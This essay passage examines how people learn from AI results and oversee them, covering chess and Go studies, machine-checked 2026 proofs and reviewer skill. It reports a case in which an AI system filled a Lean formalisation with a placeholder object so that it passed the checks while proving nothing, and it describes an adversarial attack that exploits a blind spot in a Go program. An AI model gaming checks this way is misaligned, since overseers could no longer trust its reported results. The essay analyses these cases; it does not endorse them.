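In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used chess to test whether people can learn what only an AI system understands. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that separated the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which suggested that the patterns were teachable. The patterns also had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games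 than of human ones, which suggested that they were new to people.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on these patterns. They then studied the moves that AlphaZero preferred, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
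| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These results are encouraging, but the experiment was very small. Each grandmaster saw so few puzzles that the fourth one's gain could be a single extra correct answer. The experiment also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the best move available. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after 2016, when the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professionals also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these moves were better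 than earlier novelties.

The rise was so sudden, after such a long plateau, that AI is the most likely main cause, though a before-and-after comparison can't separate AI from other changes in how professionals train. Players may only have memorised some of the openings the programs play most often. That would still count as doing the work better, but not as understanding why the moves are good.

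Neither study shows that AI can restore expertise that people have lost. The grandmasters and Go professionals were already among the best players in the world, and AI added to what they knew. Someone relearning a domain from nothing would lack the background that lets a grandmaster guess the purpose of an unexplained move.

### Checking what the machine teaches

Both studies also used AI to mark the answers. A grandmaster's solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and a Go move counted as good if a program rated it highly. This is reasonable in games where programs are much stronger than people, but a learner who learned one of the program's mistakes would get full marks for it.

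Even superhuman programs make such mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. A student who had learned to judge these positions only from KataGo would have thought the ring was safe.

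People could recognise KataGo's mistake because the rules of Go determine who has won, whatever any program predicts. Some other domains have similar independent checks. A programmer can test repaired code by running it, and a computer can verify each step of a formal proof before mathematicians understand it.

Checking that a method works doesn't necessarily test the explanation for it. Suppose a system teaches an apprentice to bake a ceramic part slowly and says that this lets gas escape. The part comes out sound, but slow baking might work for a different reason, such as preventing the outside from shrinking before the inside. In that case, the apprentice would succeed until someone changed the clay. To test the explanation, someone would have to vary the gas and the shrinkage separately, much as the Fogbank scientists had to work out which of the many differences between the old and new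 processes mattered.

Relearning a domain from a machine would therefore resemble doing research with an unusually well-informed adviser. The system could suggest what to try, which should save people years of dead ends. They would still need laboratories or real cases, enough knowledge of neighbouring subjects to design a fair test, and permission to make mistakes. These are easiest to provide when a failed test is cheap and quick, as in software. If the result of a decision takes 20 years to appear, as with some medical treatments, or if important failures are very rare, learners would have to accept most of what the system taught them without testing it.

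## Correct results without human understanding: mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether human understanding matters once the answers are right, because a computer can check every step of a proof that no person has followed. A doctor who can't explain a system's advice also has to consider that it may be wrong, whereas mathematicians can now be sure that a theorem is true without knowing why. In 2026 this happened with the most famous open problem in mathematics.

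### What AI proved

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether they can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Real fluids can't do this, but Scientific American reported that the equations can. Kakaes wrote in *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, that the work took 10,000 AI agents.

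On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once that solved or made progress on more than 370 problems. Almost all of them came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. About 45% came with computer-checkable proofs, by the Xena Project's count in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month.

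On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. Alpöge published 17 million lines of computer code and no readable version. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to 60,000 pages. Independent experts confirmed the proof within a day. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

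### How Lean certifies a proof

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which every definition and step must be explicit. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first has to define an even number, such as a number of the form k + k. They then have to show that (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b), using rules of addition already in Lean. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the same fixed rules of logic, whether the proof has three lines or 17 million, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

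The kernel doesn't check whether the definitions mean what people think they mean. If somebody defined "even" so loosely that every number counted, the kernel would accept a proof that 3 is even. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI system was supposed to translate a proof into Lean. Lean's library lacked the number theory it needed, so the system put in a dummy object with placeholder values. The result passed the automatic checks but proved nothing real. As Collas (2026) points out in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, no machine certifies that a statement expresses what its author meant.

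People therefore still have to understand a theorem's statement, even if they skip the proof, and for the Riemann hypothesis they did. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of it in Lean's shared library. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the checks in November confirmed that Alpöge's code states the hypothesis correctly and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, so it could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs.

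### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Mathematicians faced a milder version of this situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken knew the strategy of the proof, but a computer had to work through far more cases than they could check by hand.

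The proof caused a controversy. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston argued that people had few doubts about the theorem or the proof, but were unhappy because they also wanted to understand the proof. He compared them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes, only to find that they didn't really want a list.

Avigad has a small example of what such people are missing. The numbers 5 and 13 are each the sum of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²), and so is their product, 65 (7² + 4²). This works for any two such numbers, because

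(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm this by multiplying out both sides, but the formula seems arbitrary. A second proof uses complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Mathematicians call a² + b² the norm of a + bi, and it is easy to show that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. A sum of two squares is the norm of a complex number with whole-number parts, so the product of two such sums must also be a sum of two squares.

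The second proof also helps with what-if questions, such as whether numbers of the form a² + 2b² behave in the same way. They do, because the argument still works with a square root of −2 in place of i. For example, 3 (1² + 2·1²) and 11 (3² + 2·1²) have this form, and so does their product, 33 (1² + 2·4²). A person who had only checked the first formula would have to start again.

Mathematicians are now in that person's position with the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody can understand 17 million lines in the sense Buzzard described to Fortune (2026), which is to make something "fit in your brain" so that you could regenerate the result from the idea.

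### Whether an answer is a solution

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) turn this difference into a claim about what counts as solving a problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that people can grasp, explain to other experts and use to make further progress. Until AI separated the two, they went together because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it.

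De Toffoli and Duede argue that a solution must be both logical and intelligible. They accept that the Lean proof makes the Navier–Stokes result certain, and they call that an important contribution, but they think OpenAI has so far supplied an answer but not a solution. They apply the same standard to ideas without complete proofs. Their example is Thurston, who announced a major theorem in geometry without publishing enough of the proof. Critics warned that this could hold up other people's work.

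Mathematicians' habits count against this claim. They often use theorems whose proofs they have never read, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge in a later article, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Some even use statements that nobody has proved. Yates estimates that mathematicians have published hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...". All of these became theorems in November, and none depends on anyone knowing why the hypothesis is true.

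De Toffoli and Duede reply that a proof still differs from an expert's word, because a mathematician can in principle check it alone. Someone could in principle read Alpöge's code too, but at one line a second it would take 197 days of nonstop reading.

A better defence is that when a mathematician cites an unread theorem, somebody else has usually followed the proof. This meets Hardwig's condition that a chain of appeals to authority must end with a person who has the evidence. But that person may be a less reliable guide to the truth than Lean. In August 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a "complex structure" on the six-dimensional sphere, roughly a consistent way to describe every part of the sphere with complex numbers. An influential 1996 paper had asserted that this was impossible. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, and it may be one reason so few people found the right answer.

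Someone who has followed a proof can also say whether its method would work on a similar problem, which a check in Lean doesn't show. So De Toffoli and Duede are right that people wanted more from the famous problems than confirmation that a proof is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered $1 million for the Navier–Stokes problem, explains that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". But De Toffoli and Duede's definition is too strict for mathematics in general, since many users of a theorem need only a certified answer.

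### Theorems as the wrong currency

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration. Terence Tao, who signed it, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians discussed and simplified these ideas for years, until they could teach them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies that treat problems as a benchmark will produce true-or-false verdicts faster than anyone can extract ideas from them.

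The medallists also point out that mathematicians often give students problems to develop their skills. If AI solves those problems first, students could miss the chance to develop those skills, the same never-skilling that occurred in surgery when the use of a robot deprived trainees of practice.

*Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by 19 September. It also reports objections from economists such as Joshua Gans, who sees the dispute as "a loss of control from incumbents". The medallists do have a position to lose, but they won it by solving hard problems, so they have little to gain from arguing that solved problems were only ever a proxy.

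David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, had already made a similar argument against the profession itself in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He contrasts "official math", the formal business of deriving theorems from axioms, with "secret math", the intuition that leads people to the right concepts. He argues that mathematicians care about secret math but reward one another for official math. Bessis jokes that under their unwritten rules "definitions are worth zero points" and the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems.

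Bessis offers his own career as evidence. One of his best theorems was shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He never submitted the paper containing it to a journal, but he used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that made his reputation. On this view, AI has made proved theorems abundant, but they never mattered as much as people thought, and what mathematicians really valued is still scarce.

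In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) explains why the mistake used to do little damage. Someone who solved a hard problem usually also invented a technique, trained students in it and attracted other researchers, so the number of solutions was a fair measure of all of these. The measure fails once a system can produce solutions without the rest.

AI may eventually develop good mathematical concepts too. Collas wrote in August that no system yet chooses which definitions are worth making, but that nothing known rules it out. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years AI will propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). If he is right, mathematicians can't defend their profession by pointing to what AI can't do. The argument about proxies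 would still hold, because it concerns what people want from theorems.

### Technical debt and intellectual debt

In software, technical debt is the extra work programmers create for later by taking a shortcut now. In his essay *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the MIT mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that understanding can't simply pass from an author to a reader. Readers have to question the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which is why mathematics classes assign problems. Cohn considers a discovery that nobody has worked through in this way to be just words on a page.

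By this standard, current AI systems leave other people a lot of work. Cohn complains that they often produce "math slop", meaning solutions that may be correct and even original but are full of elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications. Working through such a solution can be very unpleasant, and mathematicians get less credit for clarifying a discovery than for making it. Cohn contrasts these solutions with Maryna Viazovska's solution to a problem he had worked on for years. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution gave him and others new lines of research.

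Cohn also mentions Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, which is long, has had little impact, and which other mathematicians have been unable to fully understand. This example is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians can't safely use the result without knowing whether it is true. If Lean had certified the proof, they could use the result immediately, even without understanding the proof.

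Cohn has a better argument for understanding, which is that people need it to ask the right questions. Someone who only receives answers probably won't ask for what would help them most. If so, understanding is useful even when every answer is correct.

In 2019, Jonathan Zittrain described a related problem he calls "intellectual debt", which people build up when they accept answers that work without a theory of why they work. One unexplained answer may do no harm, but the risk grows when systems build on one another. For example, a doctor who knows how two drugs work can often predict a bad interaction, but otherwise somebody has to test the pair. Ten unexplained drugs make 45 pairs to test, and 100 make 4,950.

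Certified theorems don't interact like this. If Lean has confirmed A, and has confirmed that A implies B, then B is true no matter how long the chain gets or how little anyone understands it. Mathematics therefore avoids the most dangerous part of intellectual debt, at least where people have checked the definitions. It still has the problem that Cohn describes, that people can rely on a result without knowing what else its ideas could do. In a domain without anything like Lean, people who accept unexplained answers face both problems.

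### The case for optimism

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, thinks people will keep up. In *Math after AI* he argues that humans have always coped with complexity by inventing better abstractions. Quantum mechanics took generations of brilliant people to develop, and universities now teach it to undergraduates. Barak expects AI to compress its own discoveries in the same way. People may not follow every step of a proof, but nobody checks by hand that a computer has multiplied two large numbers correctly either.

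The comparison with multiplication is only partly convincing, because people already understand what a calculator does. The same is true of the four-colour theorem, where mathematicians understand the strategy and use a computer to check the cases. The Riemann proof will be comparable when somebody can describe its strategy. Barak's historical argument is stronger, but in his examples the people who invented the abstractions were also trying to understand the subject. AI systems would produce readable mathematics only if AI companies wanted it enough to train them to do so.

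AI systems may already be making progress. Tao describes a test called First Proof, in which experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and quality of writing. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The systems were publicly available in May 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Matt Baker, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, already uses AI to understand ideas that interest him. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, he argues that if the main point of mathematics is to improve human understanding, AI is a very useful tool. He suspects that many of his pessimistic colleagues really value the sense of illumination that comes with proving a theorem themselves. Baker also describes himself as angry and in mourning over what the profession may lose, but he expects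 that people will still want someone to understand and explain new mathematics.

Baker's experience is compatible with Cohn's claim that understanding takes effort, since a good explanation can make the effort more productive. It may have done so for the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked for explanations. Tao raises a subtler difficulty. When people write up a proof, they tend to slow down at the points they found hard, with an apologetic remark or an unusually careful step, which shows readers where to concentrate. A very polished AI version could present the easy and hard steps in the same smooth style, which would make it difficult to learn from even if it were pleasant to read.

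Others think a certified answer is progress even if no explanation ever follows. Yates argues that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirms an enormous amount of work that assumed it was true. This benefit is somewhat smaller than it sounds, because nearly all mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. An unexpected answer can be worth more. After the discovery about the six-dimensional sphere, nobody needs to spend another career trying to prove that the structure doesn't exist. "Maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer", the geometer Philip Engel told Kakaes.

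### Proofs that people have digested

Mathematicians call the work of turning a proof into something they understand "digestion", and by December 2026 they had digested several AI results. The first was OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, announced on 20 May. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the AI found arrangements with far more pairs than he had conjectured. Later that month, a group including Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin published a shorter version, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). They traced the crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory, according to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026).

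That disproof soon inspired people to disprove another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers, as Huang (2026) recounts in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*. The medallists' worry that AI's answers won't lead to further mathematics did not hold in this case.

Mathematicians also digested other results quickly. On 20 July, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about polynomials, and Tao published a digestion the next day. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described the nearly 100-page paper on the six-dimensional sphere as "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Engel wrote a clearer account within about three weeks, although Abouzaid warned that the real work of digestion had only begun.

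The best-documented case comes from OpenAI's October release. One of its papers answered three questions about unit fractions, which have a 1 on top, like 1/2 or 1/18. Lean had confirmed the proofs, but Bloom and van Doorn (2026), in *Optimal bounds for the length and number of unit fraction representations*, found the paper hard to read and full of unnecessary material. They published a simplified version in November.

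The main question was how many different unit fractions you need to add up to a given fraction a/b between 0 and 1. An obvious method is to keep subtracting the largest unit fraction that fits, but this can be very wasteful. For 641/796 it produces 13 fractions, one of which has a denominator of 1,348 digits, when five will do:

641/796 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20 + 1/199 + 1/3980

The new theorem states that a constant multiple of log log b is always enough, and nobody can improve on this except in the constant. If b has a million digits, log log b is about 15. The best bound before AI was a multiple of the square root of log b, which is about 1,500 for the same b.

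Bloom and van Doorn explain the idea that made this possible. The older approach uses a number n with many divisors and splits the numerator into a sum of those divisors. For 5/9, you could write 5 as 3 + 1 + 1, since 3 and 1 both divide 9. Dividing each piece by 9 gives 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/9. The new approach allows the pieces to be fractions, as long as each piece's numerator divides n. You can then write 5 as 9/2 + 1/2, and dividing by 9 gives 1/2 + 1/18, which is one fraction fewer. The full proof finds such pieces by combining known results about prime numbers and remainders in a way that Bloom and van Doorn call "both new and delightful".

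They can also answer what-if questions about the proof. One step uses Ivan Vinogradov's powerful theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Bloom and van Doorn point out that a weaker result with a more elementary proof would also work, though it would give a larger constant. The Lean check showed that the step was valid, but didn't show that the weaker result could replace the theorem.

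This case supports both sides. The AI paper contained a good idea that its text obscured, as Cohn would expect, and two specialists had to bring it out. But they did so in under two months, and ChatGPT helped early on by explaining parts of the proofs to them.

The harder problem is the quantity. If each of the 722 manuscripts needed two people for a month, digesting them all would take about 120 person-years. Only a few specialists can digest any given paper, so the work can't be shared equally among the 7,000 people who had signed the medallists' declaration by mid-September, which would take each of them about six days. AI systems can also produce the next 722 manuscripts much faster than people can train more specialists. Tao expects "proof indigestion", in which correct results pile up faster than mathematicians can absorb them. The results that people have digested so far may also be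 the easiest or most attractive ones.

The Riemann proof will be a much harder test. Jack Thorne, a number theorist, lectured on it to a packed hall in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. One number theorist who looked at the code said it contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years, so specialists should recognise many of the parts. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, perhaps very soon. But Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains the kind of new ideas mathematicians hoped for.

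It isn't clear that this is a case of machine-only understanding. Claude did the work, but 60,000 unreadable pages are poor evidence that it can explain why the proof succeeds. If it can't, no person or machine currently understands the proof. Mathematicians could find out more by asking Claude which parts of the argument would still work for a related problem and using Lean to check its answers.

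## Whether matching criteria make human understanding unnecessary

Lean can certify a proof because the rules of logic stay the same. No program can certify in this way that a system which plans bus routes or recommends treatments will go on choosing what people want. Suppose, though, that such a system has chosen well so far, and that the last people who understood its work have retired. The main practical reason to worry anyway is this argument:

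1. The match between the system's criteria and human values may be coincidental.
2. Circumstances and human values change, and a coincidental match can then end.
3. When it ends, somebody must notice.
4. Noticing takes an understanding of the domain.
5. So losing that understanding is dangerous even while the match holds.

Losing expertise is dangerous even before anything goes wrong, because expertise takes years to rebuild. If a town starts training planners only when its bus timetable goes wrong, it will have nobody to fix the timetable for some time. This argument concerns only the instrumental value of understanding, so it would fail if people knew that the AI's criteria would keep matching their own.

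### Whether a match will last

A good record is weaker evidence of a robust match than it seems. If a system has made 10,000 decisions without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But this limit applies only to the same kind of decision under the same conditions. The system that planned the town's buses, for example, had a good record until the clinic moved and the conditions changed.

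Engineers might build a system whose match is robust. The argument's premise would then be false, and nobody would need to understand the domain as a precaution. But the argument requires only that people can't rule out a coincidence, and they can't rule it out until they have evidence that the engineers succeeded.

Conditions sometimes change because people start using the system. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as safer than average, which was accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care, it would have sent asthmatics to ordinary wards, where more of them would have died. The researchers were suspicious of the ranking because doctors know that asthma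 makes pneumonia more dangerous. They preferred a less accurate model because they could see how it used asthma in its predictions and correct it.

Values change too. In the 1950s many doctors hid cancer diagnoses from patients to spare them distress, and most doctors now consider this wrong. If a system had learned to keep patients calm, doctors then would have approved of it and most would now object, even though the system had stayed the same. Some domains are more stable, such as chess, whose rules are unlikely to change much, and arithmetic, which nobody expects to revise.

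It is less clear that a person has to be the one who notices when the match ends. A system might detect the change itself, adjust and tell people what it had done. But people are unsure whether it would, since a system whose criteria matched theirs by coincidence has no particular reason to track their values. People harmed by bad decisions may also notice without any expertise. Patients stranded at a bus stop know at once that something is wrong, though a patient who gets a slightly worse drug than the best one available usually doesn't.

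### What skilled reviewers add

Suppose a system approves or refuses 10,000 requests for home care a year. Its criteria drift, and 2% of its decisions, or 200 a year, are now wrong. People review 200 decisions a year, chosen at random, of which about four will be wrong. If reviewers recognise a wrong decision with probability r, the chance that they catch at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.02r)^200

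The table uses invented numbers to compare reviewers who understand home care with reviewers who have mostly lost that understanding, as supervisors of automated work tend to.

| | Recognise 80% of wrong decisions | Recognise 2% of wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions caught per year, on average | 3.2 | 0.08 |
| Chance of catching at least one in a year | 96% | 8% |
| Chance of catching three or more in a year | 62% | less than 1 in 10,000 |
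| Average time until the first catch | about 4 months | about 13 years |

The row for three or more matters because managers may dismiss a single wrong decision as a one-off. The unskilled reviewers could match the skilled ones by checking more decisions, but they would need to check 8,000 of the 10,000 each year.

Even this overrates the unskilled reviewers, because it ignores false alarms. Somebody who objected to 2% of all decisions at random would also catch 2% of the wrong ones. Among the 200 reviewed decisions, that person would object to about four good decisions a year and to a bad one about once in 13 years, and could not tell the bad one from the rest.

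Managers would also struggle to discover that the reviewers had lost their skill, because unskilled reviewers of a system that has drifted approve almost everything, just as skilled reviewers do when a system makes no mistakes.

### Watching results instead

In a 2019 essay about medicine, the philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known reason to doubt that safety depends on understanding. Doctors have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works, but some treatments with a convincing explanation have harmed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer coming back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and stopped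 early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

London concludes that careful testing of results matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is poor. He wants hospitals to use an opaque system only for tasks for which researchers have tested its accuracy, to compare it with usual care in trials, and to keep auditing it as conditions change.

In the home care example, this could work very well. Suppose every wrong decision turns out badly, and so do 5% of good ones, through bad luck. About 500 cases a year end badly before the drift, and about 690 after it. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 22, so a clerk who knew nothing about home care could see that something had changed.

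But if only 10% of the wrong decisions turn out badly, compared with 5% of the good ones, the total rises from 500 to just 510. The clerk would need about 19 years of records before the excess was twice as large as the usual variation. Counting results is therefore a good way to catch errors that do obvious and immediate harm, but not errors that make bad results slightly more common or whose effects appear late. Skilled reviewers might find either of these last two kinds within months.

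London's medical examples also involve more human understanding than they seem to. A psychiatrist who can't explain how lithium works still knows what mania looks like, what an overdose does and which patients need watching. The researchers in the vitamin trial knew to count cancers and deaths. Noticing trouble requires only enough knowledge of the domain to recognize a good result and to tell when a case no longer resembles the ones in the trial. London would have refuted the argument if it required a correct theory of the underlying mechanism. A hospital that followed London's advice with the pneumonia network would need someone who knew why asthmatics were surviving.

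A similar reply applies to computational reliabilism, a theory of when people may trust a computer simulation whose steps they can't follow. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that a researcher can justifiably believe a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next one will be good too, while one that an unreliable machine made by luck does not.

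They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results fit observations;
- agreement between simulations with different structures;
- the past successes and failures of the methods used to build it;
- the knowledge of experts.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself. But the other three sources also depend heavily on experts, who decide what range of results is acceptable and judge whether two models are alike in relevant ways. In climate science, where data are scarce, Durán and Formanek give expertise a more prominent place than comparison with observations.

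London, like Durán and Formanek, mainly defends opaque models in domains that people still understand, so neither argument shows that people could do without radiologists or climate scientists.

### Faster wheels without better theories

People have often improved technology without understanding it. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested how far this can go in a 2019 experiment with French university students. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a one-metre track, and a student could slide a weight along each spoke to make it roll faster. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where its centre of mass was. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in the chain.

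The average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour among the first students in each chain to about 146 among the fifth, when the maximum was about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 out of 10 and the fifth averaged 4.5, so the students' understanding hadn't changed even though the wheels had become much better.

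In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but this did not noticeably speed up the improvement. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors mostly tried wheels that fitted it, so they learned more about that factor and less about the other. A partial explanation from an AI system could limit a newcomer's learning in the same way, so it may be no better than having no explanation.

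Other researchers dispute how much the experiment shows. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin praises the design but points out that imperfect understanding is still useful, since the students avoided settings that would obviously have slowed the wheel. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* adds that the students had all learned some physics at school. The result may also depend on details of the task, since *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites another study with the same experimental framework in which understanding did help people improve.

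Even if Derex's result is right, it doesn't show that people can safely lose their understanding, because the conditions were unusually favourable. Every student learned the exact speed of every wheel, and the track never changed. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique may succeed while the situation stays the same, but will often need to know why it worked to adapt it. Derex's prediction test measured something close to this ability, because students had to answer a what-if question about each pair of wheels. They did not get better at it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a domain's results can improve while people stay poor at judging unfamiliar cases.

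### Letting another AI system check

The checker could be another AI system instead of a person. Suppose a second system judges the same 10,000 requests for home care and also gets 2% of them wrong. If the two systems' errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same request four times a year. If a third system with independent errors joins them and the majority decides, wrong decisions fall from 200 a year to about 12, a larger reduction than any team could achieve by reviewing 200 decisions.

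Two systems' errors are independent if learning that one got a case wrong makes it no more likely that the other did. This condition is hard to meet because the systems may have learned from the same records, or one from the other's answers. Their developers may have trained both to improve the same flawed measure, and some requests may mislead almost any system. If half of each system's errors come from a shared source, they will be wrong together about 100 times a year instead of four. Developers can reduce the overlap by using separate data, methods and measures. To measure how much remains, they need cases in which somebody knows the right answer in some other way.

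Durán and Formanek describe a comparison that shows the value and limits of checking one simulation against another. Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated an influenza-like epidemic in Italy in two ways. One simulation represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into larger groups connected by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second infected a larger share of the population, by 5 to 10%. The researchers expected this difference because the second simulation left out the detailed pattern of who meets whom. Their understanding of epidemics let them tell a harmless disagreement from a worrying one. But they had given both simulations the same starting conditions, so agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

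Changes in human values create a harder problem. If all three home care systems learned to keep elderly people safe, but the public has since come to care more about letting them take risks in their own homes, the systems may still agree perfectly. Even if they make independent mistakes about their shared goal, comparing them won't show that the goal is out of date. Somebody has to ask people what they want and compare their answers with what the systems are doing. An AI system could conduct the interviews, but people can answer usefully only if they understand enough to see what the choices involve.

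Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept that a machine may sometimes be the right overseer, but argue that people can respond to situations in ways nobody can write down as rules. If somebody could, they reason, engineers would probably have put the rules into the machine. This reasoning is unconvincing because systems that learn from examples can acquire abilities that no one has written down, which is one reason they are opaque.

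Wood and Rebera give a better example, in which a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard watches the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. The guard needs only an ordinary ability to recognise a weapon, not knowledge of the software. In many domains, though, the equivalent ability takes years to learn.

### Hurricanes and children at risk

How much people need to understand depends heavily on how soon, and how publicly, they find out that a decision was wrong. Weather forecasters find out within days, but Leonard Snellman still saw a danger in automation while heading scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), he called it "meteorological cancer". A forecaster could come to work, accept the computer's forecast, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge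 of meteorology. Managers criticised forecasters who departed from the computer's forecast and were wrong, but seldom praised those who did so and were right. Snellman thought that expecting such forecasters to perform well in a crisis was like expecting it of an athlete who never practised.

His region responded with a competition. From December 1975, it compared each office's rain forecasts with the computer's, sent out the results every week and ranked the offices by how much they had improved on the computer. That winter the offices issued the best rain forecasts in the region's history, according to Snellman. One winter is not much evidence, but it suggests that the forecasters had stopped trying but still had the skill.

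Snellman also found a fault in the scoring. At 16 airports, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, while the computer predicted 11%, but the Weather Service's official method rated the two about equal. Only someone who knew which conditions matter to pilots could see that the score missed the important difference.

For hurricane tracks, the evidence now goes against Snellman's prediction that forecasts would get significantly worse if people dropped out of making them. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead, an improvement that used to take about a decade. By 10 September, it was the most accurate model of the 2026 season and had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's own track forecasts in the Atlantic and the Pacific, according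 to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

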